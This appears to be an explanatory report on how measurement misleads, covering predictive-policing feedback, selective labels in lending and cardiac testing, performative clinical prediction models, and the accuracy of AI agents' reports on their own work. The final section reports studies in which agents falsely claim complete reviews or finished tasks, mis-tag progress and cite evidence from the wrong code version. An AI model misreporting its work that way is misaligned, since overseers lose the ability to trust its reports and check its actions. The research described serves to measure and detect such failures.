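Semsar and colleagues studied longer-run effects by simulating policing in Baltimore, and their results qualify both of the older models. They replayed 300 days of recorded crime from 2019 under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot maps, a simpler method that sends patrols wherever past crime was densest. PredPol's patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, including those where residents reported crimes. Patrols guided by maps of the last month of crime also became less even in six of the eight. PredPol was the most accurate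 method on average in seven settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police.

The direction of the drift depended on which crimes the data covered. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, as Lum and Isaac's work would suggest. With all types of crime, it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The drift was less steady than in the urn model, and sometimes eased before resuming as the pattern of crime changed. However, the simulation treats Baltimore's police database as a complete list of crimes, an assumption Lum and Isaac had questioned.

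### Refused loans and detained defendants

A bank reviews every applicant, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it through their main example, bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime or fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant before trial.

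Suppose a lender's software decides on 1,000 loan applications, and suppose we could know how every applicant would have behaved:

| | Approved | Refused | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 570 | 300 | 870 |
| Would default | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| True error rate | 5% | 75% | 33% |
| Error rate on the dashboard | 5% | No data | 5% |

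The lender can see only the "Approved" column. Its dashboard divides 30 defaults by 600 loans and shows a 5% error rate, but the software misclassifies a third of all applicants.

The displayed error rate can also improve when the software gets worse. If the lender sets the software to approve only the 300 safest applicants, and six of them default, the displayed error rate falls to 2%. But the software now also refuses 576 people who would have repaid, so it is wrong about 582 of the 1,000 applicants. A lender may reasonably care more about a default than about a lost customer, but it still needs to estimate how many good customers it is losing, and the dashboard doesn't provide that estimate.

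Retraining the software on the approved cases can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only people with a certain trait, all of whom turn out well. A new model trained only on those people moves to the most extreme setting available, because the data contains no case that would count against it.

One way to estimate the missing outcomes without approving some applicants at random is to predict them with another model, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. The dashboard would then cover all applicants, but its error rate would be partly based on predicted outcomes, and the second model would also have learned from approved applicants.

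*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions an approach that uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so the lenient judge's cases supply some of the outcomes missing from the strict judge's. This doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains. The paper itself concerns neurological patients, whose treatment determines whether anyone observes a recovery. Where the outcome remains uncertain, experts estimate what would probably have happened, and the paper evaluates those cases separately from cases with known outcomes.

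All these methods become less reliable when the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the file. A judge might release one of two defendants with identical records because of something said in court. What the released defendant goes on to do is then a poor guide to what the other would have done. For this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for certain measures of error. Getting a single value requires assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of release.

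### Patients whom nobody tested

Missing outcomes can make a model look more accurate than it is, and can also cause it to rank people in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this ranking problem with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors use an ECG to help decide whether a patient needs cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test that can reveal a blocked artery. Only patients who have catheterisation get a definite diagnosis, and some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG.

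Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs and 50 of them have heart disease that an ECG cannot detect. Based on symptoms or blood results, doctors send 40 of those 50 for the invasive test, along with 40 of the 950 healthy patients. Half of the tested patients are ill, compared with about 1% of the untested ones (10 of 920). Among patients with alarming ECGs, doctors test nearly everyone, so the tested patients closely resemble the whole group. A model trained only on the ECGs and diagnoses of tested patients can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. If this effect is large enough, it outweighs the real warning signs in the abnormal ECGs.

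Schubert and colleagues trained three models on emergency patients who had been catheterised, to predict which would need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days. On average, the patients they rated as riskier had fewer such events.

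Those two sets of scores are not directly comparable because they measure different outcomes, and a major cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. A second experiment addresses the first problem by using the same outcome measure for every model. Using data from a hospital in Chongqing, the researchers trained models in the same way on different diagnoses and tried them all on the same untested patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310. The choice of outcome measure can't explain that difference.

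This goes beyond the older warning that accuracy among tested patients may not carry over to everyone else. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, the ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and some of the disease was invisible to the model. Giving more weight to the kinds of patient who were less likely to be tested prevented the reversal if the weights were based on everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, but not if they were based on the ECG alone. The problem is easier in the urn, where the chance of each patrol is known because the urn sets it, whereas a hospital would need to reconstruct why each doctor ordered each test.

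### What a test order reveals

A result in a hospital record exists because somebody chose to order the test. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, those with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A researcher who keeps only the patients with plenty of data will therefore get an unusually sick group.

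The timing of a test is informative too. Hospital staff usually take routine blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for doctors' morning rounds. A sample taken at another time is more likely to come from a patient somebody is worried about. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when a laboratory test is ordered predicts whether a patient will die, in some cases better than the test result does. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

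A model trained on these records can score well by detecting what the staff already suspect, without giving them any new information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and it includes control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

It also matters when a model's predictions are scored. Suppose a hospital uses software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At 14:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The software receives the order as input and issues a warning at 15:00. At 18:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A dashboard that compares the warning with the diagnosis records a successful warning three hours in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before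 the software issued it.

To find out whether the software gives doctors new information, the hospital has to score only the predictions made before 14:00. The software's data then excludes the doctor's order, but the doctor can still influence the outcome. If early antibiotics stop the infection, the patient may never meet the criteria, and a correct warning will be recorded as a false alarm.

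## What happens when acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

A sepsis warning can count as a false alarm because the antibiotics worked. This is an example of performativity, like the coffee shop's forecast of no sales. The hospital has a correct record of every patient's outcome, but the prediction helped determine those outcomes. With selective labels, by contrast, the problem is that some outcomes are missing.

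### A useful warning that looks inaccurate

Suppose software flags 200 of 1,000 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 100 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 40 of the other 800. Staff give all the flagged patients extra treatment, which prevents 60 of the 100 cases.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
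| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of flags that prove right | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the software flagged) | 71% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 140 | 80 |

Every measure of accuracy gets worse, while the number of patients who deteriorate falls by more than 40%. (The software only sorts patients into two groups, so the AUC counts ties as half.)

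The hospital sees only the right-hand column, and the same figures would also appear if only 40 of the flagged patients were ever going to deteriorate and the treatment did nothing. In that case the software was poor from the start and the hospital should replace it. The hospital can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is true, because they don't show what would have happened to the flagged patients without treatment.

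### Deaths that confirm the prediction

Suppose a model predicts which intensive-care patients will die, and doctors switch those patients from life-sustaining treatment to comfort care. Of 1,000 patients, the model predicts that 100 will die. If treatment continued, 60 of the 100 would die and 40 would recover, and 30 of the other 900 would die. After doctors withdraw treatment, 95 of the 100 die.

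| | Treatment continues | Doctors withdraw treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 predicted to die | 60 | 95 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of death predictions that prove right | 60% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 76% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| All deaths | 90 | 125 |

Withdrawing treatment kills 35 people, and each death counts as a correct prediction. The example assumes that doctors follow the model every time. Real doctors consider much more than a score, and withdrawing treatment can be the right decision for a dying patient. But if doctors did always follow the model, it could pick 100 patients at random and 95% of its death predictions would still prove right, as long as withdrawal was as deadly for them.

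*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performativity, uses a similar mortality model as its example of a self-fulfilling prediction. It contrasts that model with one that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. This second kind of prediction is self-defeating because staff follow up with the high-risk patients, some of whom then don't need to come back.

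### When better accuracy is a bad sign

Accuracy can rise because a model does harm and fall because it helps, so a change in accuracy is informative only together with other information, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

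In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, and decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The centre builds a model from its old records, in which patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

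In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. If the fast-growing group no longer gets it, only 20 of them survive that long. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, then rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse.

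Whether a rise in AUC means harm depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possible cases:

| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
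| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The software that flagged deteriorating patients belongs in the top row, where AUC falls. The intensive-care and radiotherapy examples belong in the bottom row, where it rises. AUC can also rise because patients benefit, as in the second row. There, low-risk patients stop getting a treatment, and if they do better without it, the gap between them and the high-risk patients widens.

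The table holds only when there are two kinds of patient and one treatment, the hospital previously treated everybody alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Most hospitals already treat different patients differently, so a manager couldn't just look up the answer in the table. The paper leaves those more complicated cases to future work.

The harmful cases can arise with ordinary treatments, though. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for many combinations of treatment effect and patient mix, and looked separately at treatments that help on average, since regulators rarely approve others. Some policies still harmed patients while the AUC rose, in a few cases by more than 0.1. This happened even when the treatment's effect didn't differ greatly between the two groups. Good accuracy on old records doesn't rule out harm either, because harm depends on how the treatment changes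 and what the treatment does, and an accuracy score measures neither.

A hospital might chart the model's calibration instead. A model is calibrated if, among patients whose risk it puts at 30%, 30% go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after the hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or treatment changed only for patients on whom it has no effect, so the model made no difference to the outcome.

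Calibration reveals the problem better than AUC does in the intensive-care example. The model predicted 60 deaths in the group and 95 occurred, which should raise concern. However, the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model will give these patients a 95% risk of death and will appear well calibrated again.

### Models that retraining leaves unchanged

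In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting was impossible because people would change what they did in response to any forecast they took seriously, which would make it wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes a 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. They showed that if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, there is always at least one forecast that will still come true after it is published.

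Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the mathematical version for machine learning in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data, D, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), where θ is the model in use and D(θ) is the data the world produces while people act on that model's predictions. Predictions are performative if D(θ) changes when θ changes.

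There are then two different things that "the best model" could mean:

- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a smaller error on its own data, D(θ′)

A developer can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use, training a new model on it and seeing whether the new one is better. Checking optimality is much harder, since nobody has the data that other models would have produced.

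Take a website that recommends a video. Without any promotion, 70% of fans click on it. The site promotes the video more to visitors it expects to click, and each 10 percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50% add two points to the click rate:

- fans' click rate = 70% + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%)

The first model learns from unpromoted data and predicts 70%. Once the site acts on that prediction, 74% of fans click. A model retrained on the new data predicts 74%, which produces 74.8%, and the next one predicts 74.8%, which produces 74.96%. The predictions settle at 75%, where 75% of fans click and retraining changes nothing. The model is then perfectly calibrated on its own data, but it is wrong about how many fans would click without the promotion.

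The stable model isn't the optimal one either. This example follows a biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use, and their formula gives an optimal prediction of about 83% for fans, although only about 77% of them would then click. For non-fans, who click 30% of the time without promotion, the figures are about 17% and 23%. The prediction for fans is too high, but the average squared error is slightly smaller than the stable model's because the promotion has pushed the click rates further from 50%, which makes individual clicks easier to predict. A model can have a small error because it fits people's behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or because it has changed their behaviour into something easier to fit, which they call steering.

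Repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model if people react too strongly to its predictions. In the video example it does settle, because each round reduces the distance to the stable prediction to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that each round multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how far the data moves when the model changes, β how strongly the slope of the error curve responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply that curve bends upwards around its minimum. If εβ/γ is less than one, repeated retraining leads to a single stable model.

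Retraining has very different effects in the two hospital examples. Suppose each hospital retrains its model on only the most recent patients. In the first hospital, staff treat anyone with a risk above 30%. The flagged patients have a 50% risk, so staff treat them, and only 20% deteriorate. The retrained model therefore gives similar patients a 20% risk, and staff stop treating them. Half of these untreated patients deteriorate, so the next version puts the risk at 50% and staff start treating again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this cycle, in which the model alternates between zero and one forever.

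In the intensive-care unit, doctors withdraw treatment from anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 50%. The model first predicted a 60% risk for these patients, and after one retraining it predicts 95%. They still don't get treatment, 95% of them still die, and every later version predicts 95% too. The model is stable and would pass the developer's check, but its prediction doesn't show how many of these patients would survive with treatment, because the new data includes none who received it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

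In these examples, the harmful model is stable, while the helpful one changes outcomes in ways that lead to its benefits being repeatedly undone. A model's stability is therefore no evidence that people benefit from its use. This pattern isn't universal, and a hospital could break the cycle in the first example by predicting what would happen to each patient without treatment.

Real data also contain random error. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, point out that an error in one version of a model carries over to the next by changing its data. The usual margin of error covers only the latest batch of data, so it can be much too narrow. In one test, they used a language-model router, a program whose choices determine which responses it later learns from, and the usual margins often missed the stable model.

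### Simulated retraining in hospitals

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) is among the works van Amsterdam and colleagues cite as warning that deploying a model may degrade its performance. Two groups have since simulated a hospital that keeps retraining such a model, with opposite assumptions about how the predictions affect patients.

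In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions, using records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor trusted it, they assumed the patient got palliative care and changed the outcome to death. If the model wrongly predicted survival, they assumed the patient got treatment and still died, so the outcome stayed the same.

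Deaths caused by acting on the predictions can quickly outnumber the deaths that would have happened anyway. Among 1,000 such patients, about 100 would die without the model and 900 would survive. In the main experiment, the model began with a false positive rate of 20%, so it would wrongly predict death for 180 of those 900. If doctors always trusted it, the records would show 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model. The next version learns from those records and predicts death for still more patients who could have lived.

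Adam and colleagues tested each version of the model on separate patients whose outcomes they had not altered. The false positive rate kept climbing as they retrained the model, but the AUC hardly moved. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, and that order stayed roughly the same, but the cut-off above which the model predicted death changed. The researchers reset the cut-off after every update to keep the false positive rate at 20%, as a careful hospital might, but they had to calculate that rate from records that counted patients wrongly predicted to die as real deaths.

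A model that was never updated did worse over the years than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated on data its own predictions had influenced. Retraining on only the past year's patients, which earlier research had found the best way to keep up with changes in a hospital, was one of the worst options. The problem grew more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time. The best remedy tested was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had predicted would die.

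The paper calls this a worst-case analysis. Few doctors would give up on every patient a program expects to die, and some of those patients would survive even with only palliative care.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mostly assumed that correct warnings save lives. They ran simulations on data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. When a model correctly predicted a death, the simulation sometimes changed the outcome to survival, as if staff had acted on the warning and prevented the death. The patient's file then contained the signs of a dying patient but recorded survival. A model trained on enough of these files learns that the signs are less dangerous than they are.

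In one scenario, researchers divided the records into ten periods and retrained a model for predicting deaths in intensive care after each. They set its cut-off to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a single round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%.

That is a large drop for so few prevented deaths, and they may not explain all of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly classified as safe, to represent neglect by staff who relied on the model too much. Safe patients are numerous, so even 1% of them can matter. When the share of successful warnings rose tenfold, to 50%, the average loss of specificity over all the rounds rose only from 20% to about 31%, so something other than the prevented deaths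 probably contributed. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining damages a model even without neglect.

Acting on one model's predictions can also spoil the data used to train another. In another scenario, a hospital used software to predict kidney injury and later built a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When acting on the kidney software's correct predictions prevented half of those injuries, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%. Its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. The new model's developers might never learn that the kidney software had affected their data.

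Using both models at once made some predictions invalid, even without retraining. When staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, but the other's prediction is still based on the earlier condition. Acting on 10% of the correct predictions invalidated 259 predictions. Acting on 75% invalidated 12,803, and the share of the death model's predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 49% to 35%.

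Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies for the retraining problem, marking the patients whose care a prediction had changed and leaving those patients out, but neither fully solved it. In the first scenario, the remedies repaired some measures of performance but not the loss of specificity. A journal published a later version of the study in 2023, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports similar figures from it, including a loss of 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining.

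### Evidence from working hospitals

The patients in these simulations were real, but the researchers chose how often staff followed the predictions and how often this changed the outcome. The results show that retraining can go wrong under those assumptions, but neither they nor the proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues show how often or how badly it goes wrong in hospitals that use such models. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops of this kind as "not yet observed in healthcare". Hospitals have adopted many more models since then, so that remark is a poor guide to current practice.

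It is hard to confirm what made a model less accurate, because the decline looks much the same whatever the cause. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues that tested a widely used sepsis model in hospital patients. Poor accuracy in a study like that might mean that the model doesn't work well outside the hospitals where its developers built it, or that staff acted on its warnings and prevented some of the sepsis. Comparing patients from before and after the hospital introduced the model doesn't settle the question, because other parts of their care may also have changed.

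The most useful missing information is often simply which predictions the staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to start recording this immediately. Patient files are permanent, and without such a record nobody can later separate the patients whose care a model changed from those it never affected.

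## How accurate are AI agents' reports on their own work?

Hospitals often have no record of which predictions their staff acted on. AI agents leave better records because the software that runs them can log every command and result. But few people read a long log when the agent also offers a short summary, so the agent that did the work usually also writes the display people use to check it.

### How a message from the agent ends the task

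An agent works in a loop. A program called a framework gives the language model its task, and the model requests an action, such as editing a file or running a test. The framework carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until something stops it. The agent then usually gives a final report, its own account of what it did.

The model's own output often stops the loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks and found that 13 normally rely on a signal the model generates. Some wait for an agreed phrase or for the model to call a "finish" tool. Others stop as soon as the model writes a message without requesting an action. Three frameworks stop based on their own data or a fixed limit on the number of rounds, and the researchers couldn't tell from the documentation how the remaining one stops. They picked the frameworks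 to cover a range of products, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for agent software in general.

In one test run, an agent had to fix a slow connection so that it reached at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model signalled that it was done. The software stopped because of that message, even though the measurement was available.

A dashboard can have the same problem. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, marks a run as "finished" when the agent sends a message without an action. Its code defines "finished" as having completed the current task, so an agent that stops halfway to make a comment gets the same status as one that has done the job, even though the program has a separate status for agents that are stuck. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the status reflects a signal rather than the condition people want to know about.

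### Progress reports during a task

To measure how often progress reports are right, Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as faulty phone service. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning "still gathering information", "ready to act", "something has changed but the task isn't finished" and "completed". To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checked its state. The state is the same whether an agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag until something had changed.

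Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four almost never added the tag. Among those that did, accuracy depended heavily on how far the task had got, as four successive OpenAI models show:

| Correct tags | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

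With GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5, a display built from these tags would have been mostly right at the start and end but nearly always wrong while the agent was changing things, which is when a supervisor could still step in.

The figures for the two newer models are adjusted for their reply format. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about a third of the time. The researchers' program couldn't read a tag inside the JSON, so Astra scored 0% at every stage under the program's strict rules. A framework with the same rules would have received no usable progress reports from Astra, however accurate its tags were.

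Most of the wrong mid-task tags understated progress. In the five models that did worst at this stage, 82 to 90% of the readable but wrong tags named a stage the task had already left, much as the charts in the Ohio control room kept drawing the last valid reading. The other 10 to 18% marked the task complete too early. Reading several reports instead of one wouldn't have helped much, because every mid-task report was wrong in about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 conversations that had at least two.

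After completion, Astra gave the wrong tag at 70 of 135 checkpoints, and its errors also named earlier stages. Eighteen of the errors came after it had correctly handed the customer over to a human, and 42 came before the customer had said anything to suggest that the problem was solved. The agent may simply have misunderstood "completed" to mean that the customer was satisfied, while the scoring rule required only that the repair or the handover had happened. Wang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with that reading but don't treat it as proven. Reporting a finished task as unfinished costs a supervisor some time, but it is usually a less serious mistake than the reverse.

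Researchers can't choose when a report is due in natural conversations, so they also wrote 12 scripted tasks and tested seven models at fixed points in them. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Once the meeting has moved, the agent should report that a step remains. Most mid-task failures here were missing reports, where the model left out the tag or went straight to the next action. Telling the model the correct stage in advance didn't generally close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't fully explain it.

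Another change had a much larger effect. When the researchers took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate of false completion reports across nine models rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The reports changed even though the task was just as unfinished as before, whereas a stock record is wrong because it stays the same when a jar disappears.

The choice of signal can also affect how many tasks agents complete. In a further trial, agents completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks under a framework that relied on written progress markers than under one that stopped when the model requested no action. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs in the first framework, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The two frameworks also gave the models different instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

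These scores might not hold for other models or settings. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 ran without extended reasoning, and Astra ran at the lowest effort its interface allows. But reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Grok 4.6's reasoning can't be switched off, and its score still fell from 96.4% before acting to between 45% and 58% mid-task.

### Claims of a complete review

A final report can cover hours of work, so a false one can hide more than a wrong tag can. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a set of files and write a one-page brief. The five assignments included auditing the security of a billing service and checking 240 files of mathematical proofs. Each set of files fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Twelve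 models attempted each assignment 20 times, except for one model that refused three assignments, leaving 1,140 reviews.

The researchers used the logs to work out which files each agent had seen. Under their generous rule, a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's results, even if a helper agent had opened the file. Agents were told to report how they had scoped the review, and another language model classified each report's statements about coverage.

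| Coverage and report | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 reviews (67.9%). The reports on 622 of these incomplete reviews (80.4%) were misleading, with shares ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also differed in how their reports misled. Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 36 times and never simply left a gap unmentioned, while Grok 4.6 left gaps unmentioned 54 times and made the false claim eight times.

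Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. One was a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but readers of their reports would have known that the review was unfinished.

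Even among the agents that covered every file, 17.8% had seen less than half of the lines. An agent can also see a defect without noticing it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and declared that it had checked the argument line by line. Those reports described the proof one would expect to find in the file, much as the chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* reported passing the buoy he had expected to see.

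The researchers made the assignments demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Five assignments are also a small sample, so neither 67.9% nor 80.4% is a typical rate for agents at work. However, the rule for deciding whether an agent had covered a file favoured the agent in doubtful cases.

Tests that check the result of a task rather than the agent's process also find false reports. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the databases in AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks with everyday apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after little exploration. This complicates the explanation, suggested by Smyth and colleagues among others, that agents falsely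 claim to have finished mainly when the work becomes difficult or tedious.

### Reports from real software projects

In one recorded session, a coding agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The health check result was accurate, but it was for the old version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not yet started.

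In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 work reports with the logs. Each report came from a different, randomly chosen session between a developer and an agent. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported, but the absence of a test was not enough on its own. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

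To see what goes wrong, they also sorted 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Type of problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
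| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The health check belonged to an older version of the service |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims have more than one problem. These cases over-represent mistakes that somebody noticed, so the mix of problems may be different among unnoticed errors.

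As the examples show, an unfaithful report is often based on real work. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that hung when the program started. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The test result was accurate, but the agent used it to make a claim about the real program, which it hadn't tested.

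After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded computer time. The median time was under six minutes, so a few long repairs raised the average.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The published percentages work out as follows:

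| | FaithDetector | Astra with a simple request to find unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

In one report, the detector flagged a page described as having "infinite scroll" that had a "Load more" button instead. It also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed.

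The detector compares one text with another, so it can't find an error that left no trace in the log. The researchers who labelled the claims worked from the same kind of records and could have missed the same errors. Claims they couldn't settle did not count as unfaithful, so 37.24% may be an underestimate. The developers chose to share their logs and worked on public projects, so the rate inside companies could be higher or lower.

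The problem appears in users' complaints as well as in logs. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623. In 17.3% of them the agent had misrepresented something, and in 10.3% it had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it.

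Those percentages are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misreport. Users can only complain about false reports they have noticed, which is the selective labels problem again. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of such failures to 73 experienced users, who expected the kinds they rated as more serious to be harder to notice.

### False reports, failed tasks and intent

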